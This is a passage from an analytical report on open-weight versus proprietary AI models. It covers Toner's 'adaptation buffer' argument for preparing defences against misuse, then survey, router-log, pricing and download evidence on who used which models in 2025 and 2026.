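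Toner criticises many supporters of open release for stopping there, because the dangerous capability is still coming. Toner proposes treating the time between the first private model with a capability and the first widely available one as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and developers could build the best private models into defensive software before attackers had anything similar. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines, but says experts should choose the actual measures.

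*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Withholding, by contrast, is meant to reduce the diffusion itself.

Delaying a capability's spread and preparing defenses against it can still work together. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread and values the existing lag between private models and their open equivalents. Better forecasts would also give defenders more time, because they could start earlier. In 2025 Toner thought the window to prepare for one threat had already opened, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that a short delay can help defenders, but they object to relying on it because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper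 could leave an unprepared society exposed.

If open models trail proprietary ones by about three months, defenders have about that long to prepare, plus whatever warning the forecasts gave them. That may be enough to patch important software, provided someone finds the flaws and operators install the fixes. Anthropic's framework calls for a national agency that could handle 10 to 100 times the current number of reported vulnerabilities, with a turnaround of under seven days, which suggests that the present system falls far short. Biological defences take much longer. The same framework says that disease surveillance, stockpiles and response capacity take years to build, so work that began only when a dangerous model appeared would start far too late.

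Toner's position holds up against this objection only if the work starts well before the capability arrives. Many of the measures would be worth having anyway; for example, stockpiled respirators also work against natural pandemics. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on such policies, which need legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier, and they think this explains much of the appeal of restrictions.

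Toner accepts that adaptation might fail, for example if several threats arrived at once or a new technique suddenly made models already public much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans, and Toner is more open to controls on frontier AI itself to address that risk.

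## How use was divided in 2025, by measure and by sector

In 2025, the open-weight share of model use fell among large companies, from 19% to 11% in about a year according to company surveys. It rose among developers who buy models through OpenRouter, to about a third of all tokens. Nobody measured the whole market, and the organisations behind both figures have a financial interest in it. In 2026, open-weight models gained a much larger share of tokens, but buyers still spent most of their money on proprietary models.

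### The enterprise surveys

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported in July 2025 that open-weight models handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% in late 2024. It surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at startups that had raised at least $5 million. They estimated each model's share of their workloads, and Menlo gave more weight to larger applications. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put the open-weight share at 11%, based on the firm's November survey of 495 decision-makers at American companies.

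The drop from 13% to 11% between July and November is weak evidence of a continued decline, and the true share may not have changed at all. The 13% is a share of workloads, while the 11% approximates a share of dollars, which Menlo checked against published finances where it could. With a survey of 150 people, the margin of error could also be around five percentage points either way, even if every answer counted equally. Weighting answers by the size of the application probably makes it wider.

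The fall from 19% is larger. A plausible reason is that the open-weight share in large companies depended heavily on Meta, which fell behind. Meta's Llama was the open-weight model that companies used most, and in mid-2025 it handled 9% of all workloads, about two-thirds of the open-weight total. Llama 4 disappointed in practice when it came out in April, and Meta released no major successor that year. One respondent told Menlo Ventures that their company had built prototypes with Llama and DeepSeek but now ran everything on closed models because the open ones had not kept up.

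Spending on open-weight models appears to have grown even as their share fell, because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimated spending on model APIs at $3.5 billion in late 2024 and $12.5 billion for 2025. Multiplying these figures by the open-weight shares gives about $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion for open-weight models, which leaves about $2.8 billion and $11.1 billion for proprietary ones. By this estimate, open-weight spending roughly doubled while proprietary spending roughly quadrupled. The estimate is crude, since the 19% was a share of workloads and open-weight models usually cost less, but it gives an idea of what "widening" meant.

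Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to welcome good news about the company, although it has also invested in OpenRouter, which earns money from open-weight models too. A better reason for caution is that another venture capital firm, a16z, got quite different results. Tully and colleagues put Anthropic first, with 40% of companies' spending on language models, and OpenAI second, with 27%. In January 2026 a16z surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies and found that OpenAI had about 56%. The two firms may have counted different kinds of spending. Still, when surveys disagree this much about the market leader, a two-point change in the open-weight share means very little.

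### The OpenRouter study

The best evidence that the gap narrowed comes from records of actual requests. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter. The study had access to each request's model, time, and input and output token counts, but not its text. Most of its comparisons between models cover November 2024 to November 2025. Over half of the use came from outside the United States, judging by billing addresses.

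By late 2025 open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens. Their average share for the whole period was about 27%, and Chinese models made up almost half of that. The share jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed up after the first few weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that customers were using the models in finished products and not just trying them out. That is plausible, but hobbyists who kept using a model regularly would produce the same pattern.

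Open-weight use also spread across more models. At the start of the period, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight tokens. By the end, no model had more than a quarter, and new models could gain a noticeable share within weeks. At large companies, however, Llama accounted for most open-weight use.

Logs have an advantage over surveys because a manager may not know how much of the company's work each model does. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since a router is most useful to people who want to compare models or switch between them. A company that only wants Claude can sign a contract with Anthropic and never appear in the data. This probably makes the open-weight share look larger than it was in the wider market. The sponsors also had interests, since OpenRouter benefits when customers use many different models and a16z had been campaigning for open-weight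 AI.

OpenRouter's small size is the bigger limitation. It was processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day when the study came out, according to the announcement by Aubakirova and Midha (2025), also titled *State of AI*. OpenAI's API alone had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. Adding OpenAI's traffic to OpenRouter's would cut the open-weight share from a third to less than 4%. That figure is not an estimate of the whole market, since it leaves out the APIs that Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek run themselves and every company that hosts open-weight models, but it shows that the share depends mostly on whose tokens are counted.

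### How both trends can be true

The surveys and OpenRouter cover different users, who responded differently in 2025 when Llama stalled and Chinese developers released a series of strong open-weight models. Developers on OpenRouter quickly adopted the Chinese models, but large companies mostly did not. Tully and colleagues found that these models accounted for only about 1% of the companies' use. Excluding Chinese models, the open-weight shares are closer, at about 10% in the November survey and an average of 14% on OpenRouter.

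Prices can also move the two measures in opposite directions. If open-weight models process a quarter of all tokens at 30% of the proprietary price, they receive about 9% of spending. If their share of tokens rises to a third while their relative price falls to 10%, they receive just under 5%. A spending survey would then record a decline even though their share of use had grown. Price differences could explain some of the gap between Menlo's 11% and OpenRouter's third, but not the drop from 19% to 13%, since Menlo was counting workloads at that point.

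Both measures also leave out a great deal.

| Kind of use | In Menlo's shares? | In the OpenRouter study? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | No | No |
| API contracts directly with a developer | Yes | No |
| Open-weight models bought from a host | Yes, if respondents reported them | Only through OpenRouter |
| Copies on a customer's own machines | Partly | No |
| Hobbyists and independent developers | No | Yes, if they use OpenRouter |

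Counting chatbot subscriptions would increase the proprietary share. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies spent $7.2 billion in 2025 on general-purpose assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. If all of that went to proprietary models, adding it to API spending would reduce the open-weight share from 11% to about 7%. Including consumers' subscriptions to ChatGPT and its competitors would reduce it further.

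Local use would have the opposite effect. The models that members of r/LocalLLaMA run at home would not show up in either measure. A company that runs models on its own servers might report this in a survey, but it pays no API bill for them, so a measure of API spending will tend to miss this use. Download counts do not solve the problem, because they measure copies rather than use.

Some companies also use open-weight models without knowing it. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications and built the rest. The buyer of an application may not know which model it uses. For example, the coding tool Cursor used Qwen as the base for its own model, and Airbnb relied on Qwen for features its customers see. An executive whose engineers use Cursor would probably not report this as open-weight use.

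Proprietary models almost certainly had most of the use in 2025 by any broad measure, and their lead in companies' spending grew. It is unknown whether their lead in total tokens also grew. The OpenRouter study is good evidence that open-weight models were gaining among people who could switch easily, but those people were a small part of the market.

### What changed in 2026

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a router that handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. Unlike most sources, Vercel reports both tokens and spending. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June 2026, when open-weight models accounted for 29% of the router's tokens and just under 4% of spending. Anthropic accounted for 32% of tokens and 61% of spending.

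Anthropic's models accounted for 61% of spending on the gateway and 32% of tokens, so their average token cost about 1.9 times the gateway average. Open-weight models accounted for 4% of spending and 29% of tokens, so their average token cost about 0.14 times the gateway average. Customers therefore paid around 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models, though this figure is approximate because the shares are rounded. The same job would not necessarily cost 14 times as much on an Anthropic model, since customers may have given those models harder work.

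Vercel's method affects both shares. It values every request at the developer's published price, ignoring discounts. Its open-weight share includes only four Chinese developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). This share is too low because it omits requests for Qwen or gpt-oss that go to other hosts. Vercel also has a commercial interest in promoting the use of many models, because its gateway provides access to them.

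Mozilla published similar figures in July, with open models accounting for about a third of use and 4% of revenue. These appear to be based on OpenRouter's data, so they are useful for comparison with Vercel's gateway but are limited evidence about the wider market.

The pattern began to change in July, when the open-weight share of tokens on the gateway rose to 36% and its share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending, so customers spent about nine times as much per token on its models as on open-weight ones, down from around 14 times. The extra spending went to Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 rather than to DeepSeek's models, which cost less than an eleventh as much per token. Customers used Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 for long tasks that had mostly gone to proprietary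 models.

Use of proprietary models was still growing, however. Total tokens on the gateway rose by 59% in July, which means that open-weight use almost doubled while all other use grew by about 43%. Most of the new open-weight work therefore need not have come at the expense of proprietary models. Many customers use both. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) cites Vercel data showing that teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models.

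The gateway's monthly changes are not a reliable guide to changes in the whole market. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter. Vercel found that the reversal was mostly in consumer products such as personal assistants. Swings this large suggest that a few heavy users can greatly affect each company's share. In June, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production.

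Constellation Research reports an even larger change in the daily figures, with open-weight models rising from 28.4% of the gateway's tokens on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. These figures may not be comparable with the monthly shares, because Vercel may have included more models in the daily count. Constellation Research also warns against treating one gateway as the market. In its figures for other companies, the host Fireworks says that it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which could be as much as Vercel's whole gateway handles in a month.

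Use on OpenRouter moved in the same direction. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 15 September, has only two models from OpenAI and Google in the top ten by tokens, and they processed 19.8 trillion of the top ten's 84.3 trillion tokens, or 24%. The other eight came from DeepSeek, Tencent, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Nvidia, which have all published weights, though not necessarily for every model on the list. If all eight are open-weight, then open-weight models processed at least 76% of the top ten's tokens.

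The open-weight share of the whole router could differ from that, because the ranking gives no total for each group and leaves out the many models below the top ten. One of the eight, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, was also free. No Claude model made the top ten, although Anthropic was the largest developer by tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, so the two routers evidently attract different customers. OpenRouter cautions that a high token count doesn't mean people prefer a model, since some models use more tokens than others for the same work.

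Companies' accounts also suggest a shift to cheaper models, but not specifically to open-weight ones. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents, according to the corporate spending platform Ramp. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of the rest may have gone to cheap proprietary models. On Vercel's gateway, for instance, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI's tokens in July.

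By late summer 2026, open-weight models had probably overtaken proprietary ones in tokens on at least one of the two routers, but they were still far behind in spending. Even in July, their best month on Vercel's gateway up to that point, customers spent about $10 on other models for every $1 they spent on open-weight ones.

### Programming

Companies spent about $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, up from $550 million in 2024, according to Tully and colleagues. This was the largest category of AI bought for particular departments. Anthropic had an estimated 54% of the market for coding models and OpenAI had 21%. Google, other proprietary developers and all open-weight models shared the remaining 25%, so the open-weight share must have been small. It may have been somewhat larger than buyers realised, since Cursor used Qwen.

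In July 2026, coding was the largest workload on Vercel's gateway. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens, and Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. A coding agent (a program that lets a model plan a task, edit files and run tests) may call a model dozens of times in one job. Developers can send routine calls to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, which would produce this split. But Vercel publishes only totals, so the same figures could come from some teams using only DeepSeek and others only Claude.

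### Roleplay

In roleplay, people use a model to play a character or tell an interactive story. Its popularity surprised Aubakirova and colleagues, and it helps explain why open-weight models did so much better on OpenRouter than in companies. In OpenRouter's figures for November 2025, roleplay made up about 80% of DeepSeek's use and programming only 5%. For Anthropic, programming made up about 60% and roleplay 10%.

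DeepSeek was also by far the largest open-weight developer on OpenRouter. Its models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the year, out of 33.8 trillion for the ten largest open-weight developers. If roleplay had made up 80% of DeepSeek's use all year, it would have accounted for about a third of that total. This is a rough estimate because the mix probably varied, but it suggests that much of the open-weight growth on OpenRouter was in entertainment, which a survey of corporate technology buyers would not pick up.

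The roleplay category is imprecise. OpenRouter sampled about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. It passed up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google tool that sorts text by subject. It began doing this consistently only in May 2025. One of the study's two published versions also counts adult content as roleplay, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues makes it a separate category. Customers who wanted complete privacy could stay out of the sample, and they may well have used the models for different things.

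### Scientific research

Researchers use open-weight models much more than companies do. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. "Solar" usually refers to the sun, "Gemini" may be a constellation, and many papers mention a model without using it, so Dunivin trained software to recognise when a name meant a language model and when the researchers had used that model in their work. In tests, the software matched the labels for use or mere mention 89% of the time. Another program removed statements about using AI to write or edit the paper.

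This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from those that used several. The first group is more informative about preferences, because a researcher who needs a model to classify court records has to pick one, while a researcher comparing models will routinely include both open-weight and proprietary ones.

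| Model family | Share of single-family papers, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT (proprietary) | 44.2% |
| Gemini (proprietary) | 6.2% |
| Claude (proprietary) | 4.0% |
| Qwen (mostly open-weight) | 22.0% |
| Llama (open-weight) | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | 3.0% |
| Gemma (open-weight) | 1.9% |
| Mistral (mostly open-weight) | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 0.7% |

Open-weight families appeared in 44.0% of these papers, a share that had risen steadily since 2023. GPT's share was 80.9% in 2023. Claude's share was only 4.0%, although it led companies' spending in Menlo's survey. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family, and Qwen (62.1%) had almost caught up with GPT (64.6%).

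Papers take months to write and publish, so many of those from early 2026 must reflect choices that researchers made in 2025, which makes the 44% relevant to that year too. The figure does not measure the amount of use, because a paper based on a small Qwen model run on one computer counts as much as one based on thousands of dollars of API calls. Dunivin also classified whole model families, so a paper that used one of Qwen's proprietary models would count as open-weight.

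Dunivin doubts that a commitment to open science explains the trend, although scientists have good reasons to want weights they can keep. Chinese models accounted for much of the recent growth, and use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Llama's decline is not strong evidence on its own, because a researcher who cared about openness would also switch to a better open-weight model. Dunivin's stronger evidence is that researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely to choose open-weight models, even after accounting for the paper's field and date. If openness were the main attraction, it should have appealed about as much to researchers elsewhere.

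### Health, finance and government

Health care spent the most on industry-specific AI products. Tully and colleagues estimate that it spent $1.5 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before. About $600 million of that went to software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Governments spent about $350 million. These figures don't separate open-weight from proprietary models, and hospitals that buy finished software may not know which kind it contains.

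Finance is harder to judge from the same survey because its "finance and operations" category covers software for companies' accounting departments, and so provides little information about banks. Bloomberg trained its own model for financial work early on, but companies in general have since moved from building AI products to buying them.

Aubakirova and colleagues write that proprietary models set the standard for reliability in regulated work. Their data are a poor test of this claim, though it may well be true. They sorted prompts by subject, which doesn't show whether a question about chest pain came from a hospital or a patient. Customers with the strictest privacy rules are also the most likely to run models themselves. If a hospital drafted its discharge letters with gpt-oss on its own server, neither Vercel nor OpenRouter would count them.

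## Why buyers paid more for proprietary models

In mid-2025, OpenRouter customers paid about six times as much per token for proprietary models as for open-weight ones. Many of the models they chose scored lower on standard tests than cheaper open-weight models also available there. Customers may have wasted some of the extra money and spent the rest on qualities that the tests don't measure. How much was wasted affects who is likely to control the market.

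### Two forecasts

One forecast is that a few proprietary firms will keep most of the market. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and those few can charge enough to recover the cost. The rival forecast is that open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity like wheat, which buyers choose on price because one supplier's is as good as another's. The best-known statement of this second view is a Google memo leaked in 2023, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI".

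*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared both forecasts with what customers did and found plenty of competition among hosts. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. The commodity forecast was therefore already right about any single open-weight model, but it was much less clear that buyers would accept one in place of a proprietary model.

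### How Nagle and Yue reached $25 billion

Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which signed the open letter in favour of open weights. Yue works at Georgia Tech. They collected daily token counts and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Proprietary models accounted for about 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while models from DeepSeek, the leading open-weight developer, brought in $76,000.

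Open-weight models had 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue. By the same calculation as for Vercel's gateway, proprietary models therefore cost about six times as much per token on average ((95.82 ÷ 79.33) ÷ (4.18 ÷ 20.67)). Nagle and Yue also give average summer prices per million tokens of $1.86 for proprietary models and $0.23 for open-weight models, a ratio of about eight, but these prices cover only input.

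On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the open-weight models that people used averaged about 90% of the proprietary models' scores. Some open-weight models beat popular proprietary ones. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75, against 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more, even though it cost $2.00 per million input tokens and Qwen 235B cost $0.18.

A proprietary model is "dominated" if a cheaper open-weight model scores at least as well on a given test. (Nagle and Yue were slightly stricter and required a higher score.) For each week from June to August, they found the dominated models and calculated what customers would have saved by switching:

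Savings = the sum, over all dominated models, of tokens used × (price of the dominated model − price of its open-weight replacement)

They repeated this with four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement: the highest scorer, the cheapest, and the best value for money. On average, 79% of proprietary tokens went to dominated models. Switching would have cut OpenRouter's revenue by 57.4% to 80.0% (median 70.6%) and given customers higher-scoring models.

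Nagle and Yue estimated savings for the whole market by multiplying these percentages by its size, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025. The median gives savings of $24.8 billion, and the range is $20.1 billion to $28.1 billion.

They also estimated that users of open-weight models would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed. The figure is small partly because fewer people used open-weight models, and partly because proprietary developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, that could have replaced many of the open-weight ones. These cheap proprietary models also weaken the main result as evidence about openness, because customers could have made some of the $24.8 billion in savings by switching from one proprietary model to another.

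### The size of the market

The market figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Menlo Ventures reported that spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion in 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Nagle and Yue took the $8.4 billion as spending in the first half of 2025 alone and fitted an exponential curve to the two figures. On that curve, spending grows tenfold in a year and reaches $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025.

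Menlo Ventures' press release *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) supports their reading of the $8.4 billion as spending in the first half of the year. But the $12.5 billion that Tully and colleagues estimated for the whole year would then leave only $4.1 billion for the second half of a boom year. The $8.4 billion seems more likely to have been an annual rate. Gartner (2025) forecast worldwide spending on generative AI models at $14.2 billion for the year, also far below $35.1 billion.

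| Source of the 2025 market figure | Market | Savings at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, exponential curve | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Nagle and Yue, power curve | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Nagle and Yue, straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Gartner, July forecast | $14.2 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Tully and colleagues, December estimate | $12.5 billion | $8.8 billion |

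The last figure may be too low, since Menlo surveyed only American companies and left out models served by the big clouds. Nagle and Yue also tried two other methods, which gave larger markets and savings of up to $48.3 billion. They based the largest market estimate, $60.4 billion, on OpenAI's API revenue and OpenRouter's small share of it. But that estimate would mean OpenAI had less than 4% of API spending, while Menlo found in its mid-year survey that OpenAI had a quarter of companies' use. Around $10 billion is more defensible than $25 billion, though it is still about 70% of what buyers spent.

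### What the tests may miss

Nagle and Yue say that a dominated model is worse only on price and test scores, the two things they measured. Customers may have had good reasons to choose it, and the savings estimate can be read as the value they placed on everything else. Nagle was less cautious in an interview. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes him as saying that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for a small improvement in performance.

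That conclusion depends heavily on the tests. Much of the dominated use was of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were popular with programmers. The study's coding test, LiveCodeBench, consists of short problems from programming competitions, whereas many programmers want a model that can navigate a large existing codebase and change it without breaking anything. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* similarly argues that many of the most impressive gains of newer proprietary models over open ones do not show up on public tests. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls such tests a very poor measure of capability. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, but this criticism does not obviously favor proprietary models, since it applies to their scores too.

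Small differences in reliability also matter more in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98%. They would score one point apart on a test of single questions, but if the job has 50 steps that must all succeed, the first model will finish about 61% of such jobs and the second only 36%.

The cost of mistakes can easily exceed the saving on tokens. At average summer 2025 prices, moving a million tokens of work to an open-weight model saved $1.63. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, two extra minutes of checking would use up that saving. A company that translates millions of product descriptions, most of which nobody reads, would have much more to gain from the cheaper model.

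The formula also assumes that the replacement uses the same number of tokens, which is often wrong for reasoning models. In a later example from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026), Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on a standard set of tests. Running the whole set cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol.

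### Service, trust and habit

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues that customers buy a service and that the weights are only one part of it. The service also includes software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors, a way to search current information, enough computers to answer quickly, and a contract that covers security and legal liability. Banks and hospitals may need a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong, which the weights alone do not provide.

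This explains a good deal about the wider market but less about OpenRouter. Customers there buy access to a model, usually without the developer's own applications, and can switch by changing the model's name in their requests. They may have to rewrite and retest instructions tuned to one model, but that is much less work than replacing an assistant used by a whole company. Buyers can also get legal cover for an open-weight model by signing a contract with a company that hosts it. Nagle compares such companies to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting the free operating system Linux.

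Some buyers were probably misinformed. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on their own machines could pass queries to China. They also suspect that managers pick a famous supplier because nobody will blame them. These accounts are evidence that such mistakes happen, but they are anecdotal and don't measure how much money the mistakes cost.

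Inattention is a weaker explanation. Menlo's mid-year survey found that only 11% of those building AI products had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. People who upgrade this quickly are paying attention to new models from their own supplier, at least, though they may know much less about those from other suppliers.

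### Prices, turnover and different uses

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter independently and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, which both sell access to open-weight and proprietary models. At the same score on an index that combines eight tests, open-weight models were 87% cheaper, so the price gap does not depend on Nagle and Yue's way of matching models. To explain why the cheaper models did not win more of the market, Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses real differences in capability, or that buyers value open models less because of their brand, privacy or support.

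Their results on price suggest that buyers care about cost when they are sure of what they are getting. When one host of an open-weight model charged 10% less than another for the same model, it handled about 11% more tokens, partly because OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. Across different models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison is harder to interpret because better models usually cost more, but the contrast is consistent with buyers seeing hosts as interchangeable and models as different products.

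When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it took users almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Programmers used the most capable models on average, while people translating text used the least capable and paid $0.17 per million input tokens. Overall, most tokens went to models well below the frontier. For much of this work, an open-weight model would probably have been good enough, but so would a cheap proprietary one. Late in 2025, open-weight models lost share on OpenRouter when customers started using Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap proprietary model from xAI.

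Neither forecast fits this market well. In a commodity market, products with similar scores would not differ so much in price. But the leading firms could not count on keeping their customers either, since Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

OpenRouter data may overstate how willing buyers are to switch models. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that the average OpenRouter account used more than five models, and that 70% of accounts used at least two suppliers. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others used a single model for over 90% of their work.

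### Switching in 2026

Whatever kept buyers from open-weight models in 2025 was not permanent. As open-weight models gained ground in 2026, the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in a week of January to 23% in a week of July, according to Taboga.

Much of the change, though, came from new work, as on Vercel's gateway. The four companies' weekly total almost tripled between January and July, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, while everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. Clear cases of customers leaving are harder to find. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, enough to pay for a lot of rewriting and testing.

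A later shift to open-weight models does not prove that the earlier spending was wasteful, because better open-weight models would have caused it even if every buyer in 2025 had chosen sensibly. The newer open-weight models were not always cheap, either. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than xAI charged for its proprietary Grok 4.5. Other hosts could in principle undercut Moonshot, but its licence conditions for larger companies may limit the competition that kept earlier open-weight models cheap. Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions soon after the release because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

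Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt other open-weight developers most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17% respectively. Contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that track the expected share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. These contracts may be unreliable, and other news also moved markets that week. Still, the pattern fits Taboga's view that cheap, capable models shift profits towards companies with customers, applications and computing capacity, much as free software did in the 1990s.

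The commodity forecast also depends on someone continuing to fund models that others can use for free. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate the costs and benefits of openness to developers, and found that the immediate benefits covered less than half the cost. In the paper's model, developers publish anyway because they learn from what others build and can use that knowledge to improve their next models. A developer that stopped expecting this benefit would have good reason to keep its next model private, and buyers who had switched for the low prices would then have to rely on older weights or find another supplier.

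## Which countries make and use open-weight models

Many of the models that buyers switched to in 2026 came from China. Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads of open-weight language models in the summer of 2025, and their lead then grew quickly. It is harder to tell which countries use these models, because the best figures by country cover either all AI models together or a single developer's chatbot.

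### From Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, with data from November 2023 onwards. European models led at first because of two models from Mistral, and American models took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. In March 2025 American models had 177 million downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models moved ahead in late July, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

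China's lead in downloads depended on Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million, about 82% of the Chinese total. Without them, China would have had less than a third as many downloads as the United States. Qwen did best in small models. About three-quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and in February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47%.

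Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting another model. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, while Europe's share fell from 58% to 4% between January 2024 and February 2026. Derivatives are probably better evidence of influence than downloads, because making one takes some work. But one hobbyist can upload dozens, and the count misses models that companies fine-tune in private. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but they think spam still caused most of a jump in Qwen's figures in June 2024.

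Usage on OpenRouter also shifted toward Chinese models. Among each month's ten most used open-weight models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was left in the top ten, though people may still have used Llama. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had data on every model, found that Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the whole year they were still slightly behind open-weight models from elsewhere, so China's lead on OpenRouter came late in the year.

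American developers could still produce a popular open-weight model. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divided each model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. The ratio for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2's stayed below 1. But the newer American entrants, led by Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, had only about 56 million downloads combined.

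### What the download counts measure

Lambert and Brand's report grew out of the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models and so has a reason to draw attention to China's lead. A separate study with a stricter method also put China ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

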